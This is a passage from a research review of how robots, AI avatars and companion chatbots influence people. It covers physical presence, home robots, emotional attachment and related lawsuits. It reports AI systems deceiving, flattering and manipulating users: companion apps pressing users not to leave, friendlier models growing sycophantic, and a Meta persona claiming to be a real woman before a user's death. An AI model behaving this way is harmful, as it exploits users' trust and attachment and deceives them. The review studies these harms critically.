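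Siegel's thesis (2009), also called *Persuasive Robotics*, reports results for 87 visitors. Men donated more often to the robot with the female voice, while the voice made little difference to how often women donated. Men gave an average of $2.78 to the female robot and $1.96 to the male one, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that men and women responded differently was also weak (p = 0.11), although Siegel found a more complicated pattern after accounting for whether visitors were alone. With so many comparisons among so few people, some of the significant results could be due to chance.

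The alien drink experiment gives little support to the idea that people respond better to the opposite gender. Ghazali and colleagues found that matching the robot's gender to the player's had no significant effect on stated trust or requests for help, though players reported fewer negative thoughts about a robot of their own gender.

In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 256 people to imagine that they had just had a dental implant. Participants watched a realistic AI avatar explain how to look after it, then rated how likely they were to follow the instructions. Women's average rating was 6.69 out of 7 after watching a male avatar and 6.37 after watching a female one, a borderline difference. Men showed no clear preference.

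Women rated the two avatars' appearance about equally, so attractiveness is an unlikely explanation. Benadof and colleagues suggest that women may have absorbed stereotypes about medical authority, but also note that the male avatar wore a jacket and the female avatar a blouse. The jacket alone could have made the male avatar seem more authoritative. As in the restaurant experiments, the researchers measured intentions, not behaviour.

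In a separate experiment with 650 people, Benadof and colleagues compared AI avatars with a video of a real woman. Viewers rated a realistic avatar's appearance lower than the woman's but were just as willing to follow its instructions (6.53 against 6.52). They were less willing to follow a cartoonish avatar's instructions (6.27).

Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a service robot's apparent gender mainly influenced customers who felt they had little power. Across these experiments, neither gender was consistently more persuasive, and people's expectations about who normally does a job may explain some of the differences.

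### Resemblance to the user

An agent could also gain trust by looking like the person it is talking to. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) cites research showing that people trust one another more when their faces are more alike. One explanation is that people use resemblance as a sign of kinship. Rosenberg (2026) warns in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that advertisers could exploit this by filming a user and blending hints of the user's features into an avatar's face. Rosenberg cites earlier work in which a small amount of blending increased trust, but reports no new experiment.

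The alien drink experiment shows that greater trust does not necessarily lead to greater compliance. Ghazali and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which Verberne and others examined artificial agents that looked, acted and thought like the user. Its results suggest that similarity affects trust, but do not isolate the effect of the face.

Secretly borrowing someone's features would be objectionable even if it worked poorly. The user would not know why the face seemed familiar, and the likeness would give them no reason to buy. Both Susser and colleagues and Klenk would therefore have grounds to call the practice manipulative.

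### Avatars that adapt to each user

Rosenberg predicts that avatars will eventually combine all these techniques. Augmented-reality glasses can place a computer-generated figure in the wearer's surroundings, and AI could change the figure's gender, hair, clothes, voice and accent for each person. The system would track the person's expressions and other reactions and adjust the avatar until it found what worked. Rosenberg illustrates the idea with *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which a father, mother and son at the same restaurant table each see a different waiter.

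Software can already generate faces to order, and a language model can conduct the conversation. The experiments show that changing a face can change people's ratings and sometimes their behaviour, but none tested whether a face chosen for one person influences that person more than a face chosen to suit everybody. One reason to doubt that it does is that personalising written arguments added very little in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

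It would also be difficult to learn which face works best on one person. Suppose one face persuades 50 per cent of customers to buy and another 55 per cent. By a rough calculation, a company would need to show each face to about 1,600 customers to detect the difference reliably. No single customer makes that many purchases from one shop. A system could learn faster from smiles and other immediate reactions, as Rosenberg expects, but only if these predicted what the person would do. In the alien drink experiment, liking the robot did not predict how often people asked for its help.

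A large retailer, however, could easily show each face to 1,600 different customers. It could then use the more successful face for everyone, or find out which face works best on broad groups such as older men or first-time buyers. The warranty robot, whose maker chose its face by testing, is therefore a more immediate concern than an avatar that adapts to each individual.

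## Physical presence and robot bodies

A shop could show the warranty robot's face on a screen beside the till for far less than a robot costs, so the body is worth paying for only if customers respond to it differently. Research on people gives some reason to expect that they will. *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) reviews evidence that another person's physical presence makes people more aroused, more anxious about how they come across and more willing to conform. If a robot has even part of this effect, customers may find it harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them than a face on a screen.

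Experiments since 2004 only partly support this. People often like a robot in the room better than one on a screen, but there is much less evidence that they do more of what it asks.

### How researchers isolate presence

Unlike a cartoon on a laptop, a robot in the room is a real machine, shares the person's space and is usually bigger. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers add a third version, in which the same robot appears on live video from another room. Its voice and script are also the same, so if people respond differently to the robot in the room, the likely cause is physical presence. The robot on video and the cartoon both appear on a screen, so if people respond differently to those two, the likely cause is that the robot is a real machine.

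*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental works. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more favourably, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen, either on video or as a virtual character. But people responded no differently to a real robot on video than to a virtual one. Li therefore attributes the effect to physical presence rather than embodiment. If that is right, a shop would persuade customers no better with a real robot on a video link than with an animation.

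### Counting results and pooling them

Li reached this conclusion by looking at the direction of each result, a method statisticians call vote counting. It is easy to do when experiments measure different things, but it ignores how large each effect was and how many people took part. Suppose four experiments with 20 people each find that a robot's presence raises compliance by 30 percentage points, and a fifth with 400 people finds no difference. Four of the five experiments favour presence, but the average effect, weighted by the number of people, is only 5 percentage points. Vote counting can also miss a real effect, because experiments too small to detect it are counted as finding no effect.

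Small experiments are common in this field. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies that compared a physical robot with a virtual or less embodied agent. Every result favoured the physical robot in 63 per cent of the studies, and the results went against it in about 6 per cent. But 24 of the studies had fewer than 30 participants and only 17 had more than 60. Journals tend to publish striking results, so small experiments that found no benefit may never have been published.

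*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled effect sizes from studies comparing robots in the room with robots on a screen or in virtual reality, and found much less. In absolute value, the average correlations with physical presence were 0.01 for how human the robot seemed, 0.12 for how strongly people felt that they were with another social being, and 0.19 for how engaged they were. None was statistically distinguishable from zero.

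Presence could still make a difference despite those averages. Each came from about ten studies, and for the last two outcomes the margin of error was wide enough to include correlations of about 0.4. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so presence may matter only in some settings. A separate meta-analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, gives a more precise estimate for people's acceptance of robots, which includes trust and the intention to use them. Across 30 studies with 1,944 participants, the average correlation was 0.07 and the top of the plausible range was 0.16.

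Neither team pooled results on compliance, the outcome that matters most for manipulation. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and others, in which physical robots had an advantage on outcomes that researchers observed directly but not on people's own ratings. Compliance is an observed outcome, so physical robots could affect it even if questionnaires show no effect. The best evidence on compliance comes from individual experiments.

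### Requests from a robot in the room

The clearest evidence for an effect of physical presence comes from *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011). Participants moved books around a room with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. When the robot made an unusual request, which Deng and colleagues describe as throwing books into the rubbish, participants were more likely to comply if it was in the room. They also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was physically present.

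Bainbridge and colleagues tested whether people complied less with the robot on video because it was harder to see where it was pointing on a flat screen. They added three-dimensional information to its gestures, and the robot in the room still gained more compliance. The experiment is relevant to manipulation because people had an obvious reason to hesitate, though some may have assumed that the researchers had planned the request and that no book would be damaged.

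A robot's physical presence had less effect when the robot asked people to keep working. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles while a coach gave them feedback. When they asked to stop, the coach urged them several times to keep practising, using prompts from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on live video.

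Some people kept practising for up to 11 minutes at a robot's request, but they complied less with the robots than with the woman. Physical presence and human likeness each had only a weak effect, even though Nao scores about 46 out of 100 on a standard scale of human appearance and the Roomba less than 1. The analysis covered six groups of ten people, so chance could easily have hidden a moderate effect. But Haring and colleagues found similar results in a second study of people used to a strict chain of command.

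The two requests may partly explain the difference between these experiments. People moving books were already acting in the robot's space, while people searching radar images were looking at a computer. A robot's presence might therefore influence people more when it asks for something physical and immediate than when it sits beside someone busy with a screen.

### Liking a robot and taking its advice

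A health interview study shows how much people's feelings about a robot can differ from its influence on them. Powers and colleagues had 113 people discuss exercise, diet and other habits with Pearl, a robot about the height of a small child, or with a drawn character modelled on it. The robot spoke and the participants typed. Some of its questions were sensitive, such as whether they had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

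| Measure | Character on a monitor | Character on a large screen | Robot on video | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
| Rating for competence | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Words about their own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |

People rated the robot in the room most highly, but it did not clearly influence them more. They stated slightly healthier intentions to it than to the robot on video, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Afterwards, the experimenter offered everyone a bowl of chocolate and health bars, and the groups did not differ in how many calories they ate.

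People also told the robots less about themselves than they told the drawn characters. This counts against the fear that a robot's presence will lead people to reveal secrets that a seller could exploit. Powers and colleagues suggest that people worried more about being judged by a robot, as they would with another person.

The most worrying result is that people remembered less of the conversation when the robot was in the room. Participants heard several ways to keep the mind active, such as crosswords and chess. Those who had talked to a drawn character later recalled 2.5 of them on average, compared with 2.0 for the robot on video and 1.4 for the robot in the room. The robot may have been so entertaining that it distracted people from what it said. Some participants also had trouble understanding its synthetic speech, although the researchers adjusted for this. If the robot did distract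 people, a customer could come away from a robot's sales talk liking the robot more but understanding less about the warranty.

Other comparisons of robots with drawn characters have had mixed results. Powers and colleagues cite an experiment by Yamato and others in which a rabbit on a screen influenced people's choice of colour names more than a small rabbit robot did, although people felt closer to the robot. *Can An Android Persuade You?* (Ogawa, Bartneck and colleagues, 2009) cites an experiment by Shinozawa and others in which a robot's recommendations influenced people more than those of a character on a screen.

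Ogawa and colleagues also compared the persuasiveness of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, an android built to look like him and a life-size video of him. Groups of students sat a metre away from one of the three and listened to the same pitch for a wireless headset. The android copied Ishiguro's recorded movements and used his voice. Before and after the pitch, the students said how much they would pay for the headset. They also rated how convincing the pitch was.

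There was no significant difference on any measure. Ogawa and colleagues conclude that the android was as persuasive as the man, but only 32 students took part, about 11 for each version. An experiment that small would detect only a very large difference, and the students named a price without having to pay it. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a lifelike body alone makes an ordinary sales pitch much more effective.

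### Whether a robot has to be present

Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, came to the opposite conclusion from Li. They first had 32 people follow simple instructions from a robot, an animated version of it and a woman. A screen hid everything but each character's eyes. People found the robot more engaging, credible and informative than the animation. In a second experiment, 82 people dealt with a robot that was either across the table or on a television, and its ratings did not differ significantly between the two settings.

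Kidd and Breazeal infer that people respond to a robot because they know it is a real object, wherever it is. If so, a video link to a real robot would work about as well as having the robot in the shop. But their experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of being real from the effect of being present. The robot in the first experiment was both, so either could have given it an advantage over the animation. The second experiment used a different robot, with a face and a moving body, and included no animated character.

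The health interview allows both comparisons within one experiment, and neither theory fully explains its results. People paid attention to the robot on video for as long as they did to the robot in the room, and confessed as little to it, which suggests that being a real machine mattered. But they rated the robot in the room more highly and remembered less of what it told them, which suggests that presence also mattered, perhaps for different outcomes.

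### Human likeness and authority

If a robot's body gives it influence, a more humanlike body might give it more. McClurg (2025) summarises earlier research on this in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, as background to an experiment on a different subject. In one study, people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike. Several other teams varied how human a robot seemed and found no significant effect on compliance.

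The evidence on authority is just as mixed. McClurg describes one experiment in which people were more likely to obey a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, and another in which people complied more with a robot that had no authority. In a third, people who worked with both a human and a robot followed whichever was in charge. People also protested more when a robot set them a tedious task than when a human did, and were reluctant to accept punishment from a robot. A robot may therefore get authority from the institution that deploys it, but people do not seem to give it all the power they would give a human in the same role.

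Many researchers show people pictures or videos of robots, which is cheaper than running laboratory studies. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) give a reason for caution about this method in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*. In one online experiment, 77 people saw a picture of a Nao robot with a description that made it sound either more or less capable of thought. In another, 62 people watched videos of the robot behaving either sociably or mechanically. The description and the behaviour each had a fairly large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, on how much of a mind people thought the robot had.

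The researchers then combined the two changes in a laboratory, where 99 people played a puzzle game with the robot in person. Neither the description nor the behaviour had a significant effect. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a real encounter gives people so much other information that any single feature matters less. If so, online experiments could overstate how much designers can change people's view of a robot by adjusting its behaviour.

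The explanation is tentative, because the online participants watched for only a few minutes while those in the laboratory played for much longer, and the two groups came from different populations. When the researchers tested directly whether the effects were smaller in person, the difference was not statistically significant. The study measured beliefs about the robot's mind rather than compliance.

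### Following a robot in an emergency

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an experiment on compliance with a robot during a staged fire. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot when it lit up and pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the marked door they had come in through.

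Even with so few people, a result this one-sided is hard to attribute to chance. By a rough calculation, the true rate is probably above about 87 per cent. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Researchers call this overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. Eight years later, Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner still reported the same tendency in the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024).

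The danger seems to have made people more trusting. Computerworld (2016) reports that in the team's other experiments, which involved no emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Someone in a smoky corridor has little time to weigh the evidence, and may reasonably assume that the building's managers programmed an emergency robot to know the exits. Participants may also have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger.

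The experiment is strong evidence that people will follow a robot when they should not, but it does not show whether the robot's physical presence mattered, because no group saw the robot on a screen, followed a lighted arrow or took directions from a human guide. If everyone had followed an arrow to the same exit, the result would be more evidence about emergencies than about robots. The robot also did not manipulate anyone in the ordinary sense, since it gave bad directions openly and people trusted it of their own accord.

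A seller could still exploit this tendency by creating a false emergency. False urgency is one of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues look for in text, and a robot could create it without words, using a siren and flashing lights.

### Robots run by language models

The robots that researchers compared with screens could say very little beyond what their programmers had prepared. A robot run by a language model can answer objections and adapt its arguments to the listener, so the older results may underestimate how persuasive it can be. Studies of such robots began to appear only in 2023, and few concern persuasion.

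One exception is *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, the experiment in which people complied with 22 of a robot's 36 attempts to persuade them. The robot, a humanoid called Pepper with expressive arms, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each of the 12 participants divided 100 Swiss francs among charities, 20 school lessons among subjects and 400 grams of food among ingredients. In each case, the robot then argued for giving more to the option they had given least. People complied nine times out of 12 on food, seven on lessons and six on charities.

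The robot gave a reason in almost every attempt, and it complimented people whether or not they agreed with it. One participant who had followed all three of the robot's suggestions said it was not persuasive at all.

The experiment cannot establish how persuasive such robots are, for reasons that go beyond its size:

- Nobody received the same arguments as text, from a voice or from a robot on a screen, so the language model may deserve all the credit.
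- Nobody reconsidered their choices without hearing from the robot, and some people might have changed their minds anyway.
- The robot asked for little. With the charities, it always suggested moving just 10 of the 100 francs.
- The charities and the classroom were imaginary, so agreeing cost people nothing.
- The 36 attempts came from only 12 people, and someone who agreed once may have been inclined to agree again.

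The participants' broader attitudes to the three subjects did not change. They may have made small concessions to be polite, and a physically present robot might be especially good at producing this kind of compliance. A larger experiment could test this by presenting the same language model through a robot body, a video of that body or a plain text window, and then asking people to spend their own money.

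A body could make a language model less persuasive about politics. The text chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were most persuasive when they could supply many facts quickly, and a robot talks more slowly than most people read. Pepper also kept its arguments short unless people asked for more, and it misheard at least part of 39 per cent of what they said. Newer speech systems reduce the delays and errors, but listening still takes most people longer than reading.

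### Robots and AI toys in the home

Companies had begun to sell robots of this kind to households by the end of 2025. In October, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for housework priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. The Chinese company Unitree had announced a smaller humanoid, the R1, at about $5,900, although it suits developers better than families. AI toys cost far less. Curio sells soft toys that hold conversations with children, Miko sells a small wheeled robot, and FoloToy sells a talking teddy bear called Kumma.

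FoloToy briefly withdrew Kumma in November 2025, after the consumer group PIRG found that the toy would discuss sex and tell children where to find knives. PIRG also reported that some AI toys expressed dismay when a tester said it was time to leave. A toy can pressure a child in this way without a humanlike body. None of the experiments on presence described so far tested such toys with children.

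A body gives a machine presence and new ways to communicate. Deng and colleagues describe how a robot can use gaze and gestures to direct someone's attention to an object, or come close enough to seem friendly or threatening. It can also touch people, which in human relationships can signal trust, intimacy or dominance. These behaviours may matter more than the body itself. Haring and colleagues cite an experiment by Chidambaram and others in which people complied more with a robot that used gaze, gestures and closeness than with one that used only its voice.

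The same behaviours can help people understand. Deng and colleagues report that people remembered more of what a robot told them when it pointed at things more often, and that men benefited much more than women. The warranty robot could point to the clause that excludes flood damage, or point to the new machine while mentioning the clause, and a transcript of its speech would look the same in both cases.

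Robots in the home also need cameras and microphones to find their way around and take instructions, and a seller could use these to decide when to make an offer. A household robot might detect a rattle in a washing machine and recommend a warranty that evening. The advice could be true and useful, but it would be manipulative, on most definitions philosophers have proposed, if the maker had programmed the robot to wait until its owner was tired or upset. With NEO, the information may also reach people outside the household, because 1X plans to let its staff, with the owner's permission, see through the robot's cameras and guide it through tasks it cannot yet do alone.

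Constant access may be the most important thing a robot adds. Velez and colleagues tested a covertly persuasive assistant that had few chances to raise its subject, because users had to open the app and ask about something related. A robot in a family's home can start a conversation at any hour and return to the subject the next day. A family that has spent $20,000 on a robot may also find it harder to give up than an app, even if its advice seems biased.

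## Emotional attachment to AI companions

A companion chatbot is built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer many characters to choose from. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and that 4 per cent did so every day. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were far more popular for this than dedicated companions.

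Most experiments on AI persuasion last a few minutes and involve a chatbot the participant has never used before. An AI companion can learn about its user over months, and the user may come to care what it says. If attachment makes people easier to influence, these short experiments underestimate the risk.

### How influence could build up

Over a long relationship, a chatbot that remembers a user's worries can raise them at a well-chosen moment. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues gave half the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, but the memory made little difference to how attached they became. Participants did notice it, rating the model's memory 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the model without memory. People who used the friendlier models thought them more personalised, even when the models remembered nothing.

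Users who confide in a chatbot give it much of what it would need to manipulate them. Participants in the trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts with the AI at an average of 68 out of 100. Those who discussed emotional subjects grew more comfortable over the month than those who discussed politics. Confiding in a chatbot may be more a result of heavy use than a cause of it, though. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that people who used it more intensively at the start confided in it more later, but confiding more at the start did not predict more intensive use later.

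A friendlier model may also flatter users more. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model from very distant to very friendly, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent. A companion like that would be more likely to endorse a bad plan, and a lonely user might have nobody else to ask about it.

Companions can also simulate need. A character that claims to be lonely, or hurt by the user's absence, gives the user a reason to stay that is unrelated to what the user wants. App makers have an incentive to allow this because their income from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases grows with the time people spend in the app.

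A company could produce a clingy AI companion without planning to, by giving people what they prefer at first. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of short conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that such ratings overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly model after a month.

### Attachment and its exploitation

Someone can grow fond of an AI character while knowing that it is software, and can value the conversations for good reasons. This attachment is not manipulation by itself, but a company exploits it when it uses that fondness to get something the user would otherwise refuse, such as another hour of their time, a subscription or private information.

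In Noggle's account of manipulation, an emotion should suit its situation, which helps explain what is wrong with simulated need. If the software feels nothing, guilt about leaving it does not suit the situation, and a designer who knows this and still tries to produce the guilt is manipulating the user. In Klenk's account, a designer is manipulating users if they keep a message expressing need because it holds people's attention, without caring whether those people have a reason to stay.

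Attachment also gives a company power over its users that it may use carelessly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users described reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. The removal was not necessarily manipulative, but a company could exploit the same attachment by charging users to keep a feature they would grieve to lose.

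### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In data from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A user who says goodbye has stated a wish to leave, so anything the software does to prevent it goes against that wish.

The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. Five of the apps gave replies that were manipulative by the researchers' criteria, at an average rate of 37.4 per cent. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

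The percentages need careful interpretation. GPT-4o played the user and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". Each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye, so the audit cannot show how the apps treat long-standing users. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may be possessive by design because users enjoy that kind of fiction. The criteria for manipulation were also broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which hosts often say to guests.

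De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a curt neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

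| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent after the reply | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
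| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic. A further 3 per cent of the manipulative replies ignored the user's goodbye, a tactic the experiments did not include.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective reply added only about three messages and 80 seconds. People spent much of the extra conversation trying to leave. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75 per cent of people repeated that they were going. About 43 per cent answered politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

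The neutral farewell gave people nothing to respond to, whereas the others contained a question, a complaint or an unfinished thought. A harmless question might have kept people almost as long, but the experiment did not test one. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants had not chosen to leave.

The reply that hinted at something more to come worked by making people curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that those who received it did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than those who received a neutral farewell. People rated the hint as manipulative, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app or complain about it. Claiming to need the user prolonged conversations less and put people off. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore have little reason to give up the most effective tactic, although it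 might drop the ones that sound desperate.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to become attached to an AI, but a trial by Kirk and colleagues lasted four weeks. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how far the model sought a relationship, meaning how much it showed humour and emotion, claimed experiences of its own, confided in the user and appeared invested in them.

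They controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). If the activations are A and the vector is v, the steered model uses A + λv, so setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged. The researchers used five values of λ, from −1, the most distant, to +1, the most friendly. They could then change the model's manner in measured steps, and users could not easily undo the change by asking the model to behave differently.

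At first, people found the relationship-seeking models (those with λ above 0) more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The difference in attachment grew over the month instead. People felt sadder when the week's conversations with a relationship-seeking model ended, by about 6 points on average. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

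The effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and the friendliest model was less appealing than the one at that setting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. For 23 per cent, liking fell while sadness rose. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern. If they also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. The main analysis counted any rise or fall, however slight, so the 23 per cent should not be read as the share of users who became dependent. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI.

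A stronger sign of attachment came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down. Participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye, and 44 per cent said goodbye. People in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once were much less likely to say goodbye, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

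The relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this benefit faded, and after a month the models had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. People who spent the month discussing emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

### Text, voice and heavy use

In another four-week trial, with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI tested whether giving a chatbot a voice strengthens attachment (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the voice nor the subject significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence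 on the AI or problematic use, even though people and chatbots behaved differently across the groups.

The trial does not support the idea that a voice alone makes people dependent. But it did not measure persuasion, so a voice could still make an individual request harder to refuse.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the four measures, whichever version they had. This could mean that heavy use harms people, or that lonely and unhappy people use chatbots more. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot version but did not control how much people used it.

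The year-long study of Character.AI has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up an intensive relationship with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The links were weak. The researchers measured time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so either could have affected the other. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed that survey.

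Taking AI away from existing users gives better evidence about cause. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after the ban ended, though nearly a third of participants had dropped out by then.

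Most of these people were probably not emotionally attached to ChatGPT, since 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity. Some reported asking friends and colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an AI. Chatbots may therefore increase loneliness a little by replacing small everyday contacts, even when users aren't emotionally attached to them. But participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made an effort to see people.

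### Who benefits, and for how long

The main argument for companions is that they relieve loneliness in the short term. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief lasted up to about a week and appeared to come mainly from feeling heard.

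A stranger is a weak comparison. In another experiment in the same review, people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but those who texted a randomly chosen person in their age group benefited more. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

Whether the benefits last may depend on what the product is for. The review also reports that college students who used a wellbeing companion for six weeks had better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not. Kirk and colleagues found no such gain over four weeks, but they gave ordinary adults a general-purpose model that was not designed for therapy. Their participants also talked for only a few minutes at set times, so the trial provides little evidence about isolated people who turn to a companion in a bad moment.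 Such people may gain the most from a companion, but they would probably also find it hardest to leave an app that begged them to stay.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Averages across volunteers can hide rare but severe harm, and the public has learned of such harm mainly through journalists and courts. In August 2025, Reuters described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue in *Love, lies, and AI*. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. According to Reuters, the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address.

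His family begged him not to go. He set out at night with a suitcase to catch a train, fell in a car park near Rutgers University in New Jersey and died of his injuries three days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. It said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity with whom Meta had developed an earlier version, and did not claim to be her. *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), a summary in an OECD database of AI incidents, describes him as cognitively disabled.

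The fall was an accident, but Reuters's account links it to a deception, since he was travelling to meet a woman who did not exist. Experiments in which healthy adults know they are talking to software could not have revealed this danger, because the participants don't hold the false belief that seems to have mattered most, that they are talking to a real person.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Dawn reports that she alleged he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to Fortune (2026), her claims included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

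In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and they did not admit liability in the filings. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records, lists the settled Character.AI cases as dismissed in October 2026 and says that no court had by then found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt the same month, after the lawsuits and after struggling to earn enough revenue.

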